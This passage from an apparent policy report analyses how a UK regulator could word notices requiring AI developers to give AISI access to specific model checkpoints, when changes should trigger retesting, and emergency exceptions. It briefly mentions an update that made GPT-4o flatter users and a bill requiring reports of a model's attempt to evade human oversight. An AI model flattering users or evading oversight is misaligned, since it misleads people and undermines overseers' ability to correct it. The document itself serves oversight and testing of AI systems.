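| California's SB 53 | Each frontier model deployed | Substantial modification | Developer | Yes, in large developers' risk summaries |
| Superintelligence Bill, draft (ControlAI) | Any AI system, by its skills | Improvement that an expert would call meaningful | Developer, then inspectors and courts | Yes, within the UK |
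| Online Safety Act | An online service | Significant change to design or operation | Provider | No |
| Investigatory powers notices | A telecoms or postal service | Any change listed in the notice | Minister | No separate rule |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software relevant to a vehicle's approval | Update that affects the approval | Manufacturer, under official supervision | No |
| US medical device plans | An authorised device | Change outside the agreed plan | Manufacturer, under official supervision | No |

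In most rows the regulated company makes the first decision, which is practical because it knows most about the change. This arrangement also gives the company a reason to call changes minor. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would work together: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, and a change to a component. The component trigger limits the company's discretion most, because the company's records can prove that a classifier was replaced.

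### What "specify or describe" allows

UK statutes often let an authority "specify or describe" what it wants someone to hand over. Tax officers have this power under the Finance Act 2008, the Information Commissioner under the Data Protection Act 2018, and Ofcom under the Online Safety Act. The Competition Act 1998 goes slightly further and lets the competition authority ask for anything within a category that its notice specifies or describes.

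A tax officer who knows that a contract exists can specify it by date and title. An officer who doesn't know which contracts exist can describe them in the notice, for instance as all contracts with a named supplier over two years. The recipient then has to search its own records. An AI regulator could likewise specify a snapshot by its identifier or hash, or describe "every checkpoint that staff used last month". It would not need to know the developer's internal code names.

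These powers mostly concern information and documents, so a UK statute would still need to state that a notice can require a working model. The Online Safety Act already goes somewhat further. It allows Ofcom to require a regulated service to perform a test and let Ofcom view the results remotely.

A description can be broad and still be clear. "Every checkpoint saved since 1 March" might cover thousands of files, but the developer's engineers would know exactly which ones. The developer could object that the demand was disproportionate, but that is a different objection from saying it was unclear. "The strongest checkpoint" covers only one file, but it is unclear because two competent engineers could choose different ones.

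### How precise a notice must be before a penalty can rest on it

The courts have set general standards for notices and penalties, though they have not had to decide how to describe model weights. In *Miller-Mead v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1963), a planning case, the Court of Appeal held that an enforcement notice must tell its recipient fairly what he has done wrong and what he must do to put it right. A notice that plainly fails to do this has no legal effect, so ignoring it is not an offence. An appeal can correct smaller faults.

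The House of Lords set a related standard for criminal law in *R v Rimmington* (2005). A law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. The European Court of Human Rights had accepted in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) that laws cannot be absolutely certain, but it required that people be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary.

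These cases suggest that an access notice can probably support a penalty if the developer's engineers could work out from their existing records which files to supply, even if the regulator has never heard of those files. A penalty would be much easier to challenge if identifying the files depended on an open judgement, such as which checkpoint is "most advanced". Frontier developers have expert staff and lawyers, so a court might expect them to cope with technical language that a small business could not, but it would be unlikely to expect them to guess which of several reasonable meanings the regulator had in mind.

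A UK statute should not simply copy the wording of the EU Code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that its terms should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and it uses "appropriate" and "materially" throughout. That flexibility suits a voluntary document that supports continuing discussion between developers and the AI Office, but a company facing a fine under a statute could reasonably ask for more precise terms.

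ControlAI's draft, though careful, contains a cross-reference error. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to fail to take the required precautions, but the section that sets the penalty refers to section 13(7), which deals with the minister's duty to review an assessment. A court might correct such an obvious slip, but a defendant would certainly raise it.

A regulator could combine flexibility with certainty by using two notices. The first would describe a category and require the developer to list the checkpoints within it, with their hashes, training dates and internal uses. The second would specify which of those checkpoints the developer must make available. A penalty for withholding a model would then rest on an exact identifier, and a penalty for an incomplete list would rest on facts in the developer's records. A similar approach could work for material change. The developer would have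 to report defined events, such as further training or the removal of a classifier, and the regulator would decide which were material enough to require a new test.

Using two notices adds delay, and a developer given a week to answer the first might delete or replace a checkpoint before the second arrived. The first notice would therefore need to order the developer to preserve everything on the list until the regulator had chosen.

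## A specimen access notice and how it handles six cases

No UK bill contains an access notice of this kind, so the wording below is illustrative. It assumes that a regulator issues the notice and AISI does the testing. The Commons committee report *Guardrails for Growth* calls for a regulator separate from AISI, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. The institute also wants a narrow frontier safety bill to delegate technical decisions, such as those on thresholds and model access. The specimen therefore puts its technical details in schedules, which the regulator could update without a new Act.

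The simplest version names a product:

> The developer must give AISI access to the model that it intends to release as "Model X" for 20 working days before release.

A more exact version identifies one checkpoint by its content hash:

> The developer must give AISI access to the model whose weights have the SHA-256 hash [64 characters] for 20 working days before release.

The longest version covers a lineage and makes the developer list what is in it:

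> 1. This notice covers every checkpoint and variant descended from the training run that the developer calls [code name].
> 2. Within five working days, the developer must list each of these checkpoints that it may release, or that its staff or systems have used in the past 30 days, including in tests. The list must give each checkpoint's hash, training dates and internal permissions, and any products that use it.
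> 3. The developer must nominate its release candidate. From the checkpoints in internal use, it must also nominate the highest scorer on each test in Schedule 1 and the one with the widest permissions under Schedule 2.
> 4. The developer must give AISI access to the nominated checkpoints, and to any others on the list that the regulator chooses, for 20 working days. For the release candidate, this period must end before release.
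> 5. The developer must update the list and the nominations within two working days of any change, and must keep every listed checkpoint until the regulator agrees to its deletion.

Clause 3 avoids the word "strongest" because test scores, amount of training and permissions can each produce a different ranking. The regulator can still use the dates on the list to identify the checkpoint with the most training.

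Two more clauses would apply to all three versions:

> A. Before testing starts, the developer must give AISI a signed record of the configuration under test. The record must state the hash and numerical precision of the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and their settings, the tools, the routing and the computing budget.
>
> B. On release, a named director must sign a statement listing every difference between the released configuration and the record. The developer must sign a further statement within seven days of any later change to an item in the record.

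The full record would contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. For safety reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave such material out of the public version but give it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which adds a statement to the report. AISI could fill that role here. It may also get a chance to agree a common format with other countries. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is due to propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

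### The six cases

| Case | Product name | One hash | Lineage and list | What the record and statement add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another training round after testing | Developer can comply with the older version | New weights fall outside the notice | Covered, but the testing period restarts | A description of the later training |
| One set of weights sold under two names | Misses the second product | Covers the weights but not the safeguards | Covers both products | The differences in safeguards |
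| Stronger checkpoint kept for internal use | Missed | Missed unless the regulator has its hash | Covered if it comes from the named training run | Nothing about an untested checkpoint |
| Changed system prompt or classifier | No new duty | Hash still matches | No new entry on the list | Disclosure within seven days |
| Urgent safety rollback | Allowed, but the name hides which version returned | Matches only if the tested checkpoint returns | Could delay the fix by 20 working days | A way to check what returned |
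| Smaller model trained from the tested one | Missed if it has a new name | Missed | Missed if it learned only from the larger model's answers | Nothing, unless they cover derived models |

**Another training round.** OpenAI could have satisfied a product-name notice by giving testers the faulty early version of o1, because that version and the released one had the same name. Under a hash notice, the developer could hand over the right file and then release another that the notice doesn't mention. The regulator could forbid the release of any other file, but then every routine correction would need a new notice. The lineage notice covers the new checkpoint, and clause 5 requires the developer to nominate it. Clause 4 then starts another 20 working days, so the developer would have to stop training about a month before launch or persuade the regulator to accept a shorter retest.

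**Two names.** A notice for "Claude Fable 5.1" would not have covered Mythos 5.1. A hash of the weights covers both, but doesn't specify whether AISI should get them with or without Fable's classifiers. Under the lineage notice, one entry on the list would name both products, and AISI could ask for a record of each configuration. It could then test the shared weights once and the two sets of safeguards separately, which is less work than treating the products as two models.

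**A stronger internal checkpoint.** OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. A product-name notice would have covered little once OpenAI dropped the launch, but the lineage notice would still have covered the model because OpenAI had used it in tests.

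But the lineage notice depends on the regulator knowing which training run to name. If Internal Model 1, the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, came from a different run than GPT-5.6 Sol, a notice for GPT-5.6 Sol's lineage would have missed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a way round this by arguing that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because any description of a dangerous model, such as its training compute, soon goes out of date. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a rule of this type for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

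With such a rule, clause 1 could cover every large training run by a named company, including runs the regulator has never heard of. AISI would still need the list and nominations to know which files to test.

A US executive order of June 2026 takes another approach. It provides for a voluntary government preview of "covered models", and RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models those are. Secrecy may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but if a UK notice used a classified threshold, a developer facing a penalty could fairly object that it could not have known whether the notice applied to its model.

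**A changed prompt or classifier.** None of the three descriptions covers this case. If Anthropic loosened a classifier on Fable 5.2, the product name, the weights and the list of checkpoints would all stay the same. Only clause B would reveal the change, and it allows the developer seven days, during which many customers could use the looser version. A better rule would require notice before a change that removes or relaxes a safeguard, and allow notice after a change that adds one. Where the developer can't tell whether a change relaxes a safeguard, as may happen with a rewritten system prompt, it should give notice in advance.

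**A rollback.** Read literally, the lineage notice makes a restored older checkpoint the new release candidate, so customers would have to keep using the faulty model for another 20 working days. The notice needs an exception for rollbacks. The developer must also have kept everything needed for the rollback. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a sales forecasting system, warns that a model file alone is not enough to reproduce an earlier service, and would store the matching settings and data definitions with it. Clause 5 should likewise require developers to keep whole configurations.

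**A smaller model.** A developer can make one by pruning, which removes parts of the tested network and usually retrains the rest. The lineage notice covers a pruned model because it descends from the original weights. A distilled model may start from fresh weights, in which case the notice doesn't cover it. The regulator could extend clause 1 to "any model that the developer trains on the outputs of a covered checkpoint", but developers often use existing models to write or filter training data, so this might cover nearly everything they train afterwards. That breadth is acceptable for a duty to list models, which takes little work, but would be excessive for a duty to test them. The regulator could instead choose which of the listed models to test. It should not exclude a model merely for being small, since a distilled model may keep much of the original's knowledge without its refusals.

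### Which changes should lead to a new test

The regulator would learn from the list and the signed statements that something had changed, but not what to do about it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a different duty for each of three kinds of change.

A capability shift leads to a full re-evaluation. It occurs when a model's benchmark scores move beyond a set threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. Behavioural drift leads to updated documentation. The developer or an outsider would detect it by repeating a large set of prompts and measuring how much the answers had changed, or how well the model still kept to a required format. A component change leads to a log entry, which the developer must disclose within a fixed time. The components include system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools, computing budgets, document retrieval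 and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. A UK notice could use their structure with its own figures.

One change can meet more than one trigger. Loosening a classifier is a component change, which requires only disclosure, but if the system then refuses far fewer dangerous requests, the change also counts as a capability shift and requires a new evaluation. The proposal is weaker when a model's behaviour changes but its capabilities do not. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have counted as drift, so OpenAI could have met its duty by revising a document. A regulator should therefore be able to order a test after drift too. The proposal applies to deployed systems, so it would not cover a checkpoint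 that a developer keeps in-house.

Other proposals also link retesting to the importance of the change. According to SCL, the Commons committee would back its material-change rule with restrictions or suspension where a developer cannot adequately control the risk. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) applies a similar idea to American government agencies that make decisions with AI. An agency would have to give notice of a material model change, update its file on the system and explain the expected effect, with heavier duties for larger changes. In one example, a retrained model starts to rely on medical evidence where it used to rely on work history. The official rule has not changed, but the agency is in practice applying a different one. On this view, a change is material because of its effect on decisions and on the people they concern. The paper also warns that requiring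 a full process for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI.

Some developers already have their own rules for reassessing later versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to carry out a further risk assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The paper gives this policy only 10% on evaluation frequency. Its objection is that by the time a developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may be too large for the developer's safeguards.

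Testing at fixed intervals avoids that problem. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, argues that a fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly and wasteful when they don't. The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that changes in the evidence, and not just fixed schedules, should prompt updates. For an access notice, this suggests using the triggers and adding a six-month limit in case none of them is met.

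Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his outline for legislation includes a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. AISI's 20 working days, about four weeks, would fit within that wait. A UK notice could then cover internal checkpoints without adding to the delay, at least if Congress adopted something similar.

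### False alarms

A trigger based on test scores will sometimes call for a new test when nothing important has changed. Suppose that each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that a developer makes 20 harmless updates in a year. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one needless retest is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. The expected number is 20 × 0.05 = 1 a year, which sounds much less alarming and is more useful for planning. AISI could live with one unnecessary retest per developer per year, particularly a short one.

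False alarms become more likely if every update faces several tests. If each update is tested in five subject areas, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, there are 100 comparisons a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 99.4%, and the expected number is five.

Confirming each alarm with fresh runs would reduce false alarms. The chance of two in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with 20 updates from 64% to about 5%. However, AISI would miss more real changes. If one comparison detects a real change 80% of the time, two in a row detect it only 64% of the time, unless AISI makes more runs.

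Real comparisons would not be independent if AISI measured every update against the same tested version, because chance error in that version's score would affect all 20 comparisons. If the test looks only for increases and each version gets the same number of runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year falls from 64% to roughly 34%. But if the tested version scored unusually low by chance, alarms would keep recurring until AISI measured it again, and if it scored unusually high, AISI could miss real improvements for months. Extra runs on the tested version are therefore worthwhile, because every later comparison depends on its score.

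### Broad and narrow wording

Narrow wording gives a developer certainty but is easy to evade. A developer can get around a product-name notice by launching the same weights under another name, and around a threshold rule by splitting one large update into several small ones. For example, if a gain of five percentage points on a hacking test triggers a retest, a developer could release a 12-point improvement as three updates of four points each. If AISI compared each version with the one before, none of the updates would trigger a retest. If it compared each version with the last one it tested, the second update would show an eight-point gain and trigger one. This comparison would also catch small gains that add up when the developer isn't trying to evade the rule.

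Broad wording prevents most of these manoeuvres, but a developer may not know what to report. A duty to report "any change that may affect behaviour" would cover almost every correction to the service. Careful developers would send the regulator hundreds of reports, and an important change could go unnoticed among them. The regulator could penalise a failure to report only for the items in clause A, which a developer can check against its own records. For anything else, it could ask written questions and penalise a developer only for failing to answer them truthfully. A developer that is unsure should be able to get a ruling within a few days.

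Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist fixed triggers because these would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Such rules can therefore coexist with technical progress, although manufacturers in those industries rarely change a product 20 times in a year.

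Testers' capacity is a more serious constraint. AISI tested 16 models in its first year (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*) and more than 30 in total by December 2025 (MLex, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, 2025), or around 15 a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each made 20 updates a year and every one needed a full test, AISI would have to run 60 tests a year, about four times as many. It has grown since its first year and may work faster now, but it also tests models from other developers. False alarms at the 5% rate would add only about three retests a year across the three companies, so a rule that skips the triggers and retests every update is the greater threat to AISI's capacity.

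Such a rule would also slow developers down. If each update had to wait 20 working days for the test of the previous one to end, a developer could release at most 12 updates in a working year of about 250 days, and safety improvements would have to wait like any other update.

### Partial retesting

Much of this objection disappears if AISI repeats only the tests that a change could affect. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which is about research on AI models, says a full rerun after every release is costly, disruptive and often unnecessary. It recommends "bridge results" that connect the old findings to the new system. Researchers would publish these in a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged, even where the new results reverse it.

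*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a small, frozen set of important test cases, including earlier failures, that a company runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the system for finding documents changes. The company checks the outputs for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information, but doesn't expect the same wording as before.

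An AISI procedure could combine these ideas:

1. During the first full test, AISI notes which parts of the configuration each finding depends on.
2. When the developer reports a change, AISI marks each finding as supported, defeated or unresolved.
3. It runs a frozen set of tests on both the new configuration and the last one it tested.
4. It repeats the longer tests only for findings that remain unresolved.
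5. It adds a dated supplement to its report.

The first step resembles a proposal in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* to record the assumptions behind each part of a risk model, and the evidence for them, so that analysts can see which assumptions new information has undermined. The labels in the second step come from Reynolds, who would apply them to each claim separately instead of giving a whole system one score. For example, if a developer replaces only its biology classifier, AISI's findings about hacking remain supported, but its findings about whether the system refuses biology requests become unresolved. Schedule 1 could make this sorting easier by grouping tests under defined capabilities. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* supplies some candidates, such as the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to computer systems.

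This sorting works well for separate components but less well for weights, because even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. After any further training, AISI should treat every finding about behaviour as unresolved and run at least a small sample of tests in each area. If AISI automates these tests, they should take much less than 20 working days, and it could reserve the slower expert red-teaming for large gains and surprising results.

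A frozen set of tests also becomes less useful over time. Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may optimise for the reference tests while the model's behaviour changes in areas the tests don't cover. They expect rotating or private tests to reduce this problem but not remove it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators decide in advance what should make them reconsider a test, such as saturation (most models score close to the maximum) or contamination (the questions have got into training data). If AISI found that a developer had trained on its frozen set, it would need to test both the old and new versions on fresh questions, which would be possible only if the developer had preserved the old version, as clause 5 requires.

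### Fix first, notice afterwards

The lineage notice needs an exception for emergencies, which might read:

> The developer may change a released configuration before AISI tests the change if it reasonably believes that waiting would cause serious harm, and if the change either restores a configuration AISI has already tested or is limited to reducing that harm. The developer must tell the regulator within 24 hours, keep the configuration it replaced, and give AISI access to the new one within five working days.

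OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o shows why the exception matters. Requiring even three working days of testing before each change would have delayed both the Sunday-night prompt change and the rollback that followed until at least Wednesday evening. Under the exception, OpenAI could have changed the prompt immediately because the change was limited to reducing the harm. It could also have started the rollback immediately if AISI had tested the older model.

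Twenty-four hours is shorter than some other proposals allow. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes an American bill that would give developers seven days to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight, and Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days for serious safety incidents. A developer may need that long to investigate an incident, but it already knows what it has just changed. A one-line message would satisfy the 24-hour rule, and the signed statement under clause B could follow within seven days.

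A developer could abuse the exception by including an ordinary upgrade in an emergency fix. The words "limited to reducing that harm" forbid this, and AISI could check by comparing the new configuration with the preserved one. An honest fix can also go wrong, since an older model may bring back a weakness that the newer one had corrected, and a hastily written prompt may stop one kind of bad answer but encourage another. The permission should expire after 30 days unless AISI has completed at least a partial retest. If AISI delays the retest, the regulator should extend the permission so that the developer does not have to put the faulty version back into service.
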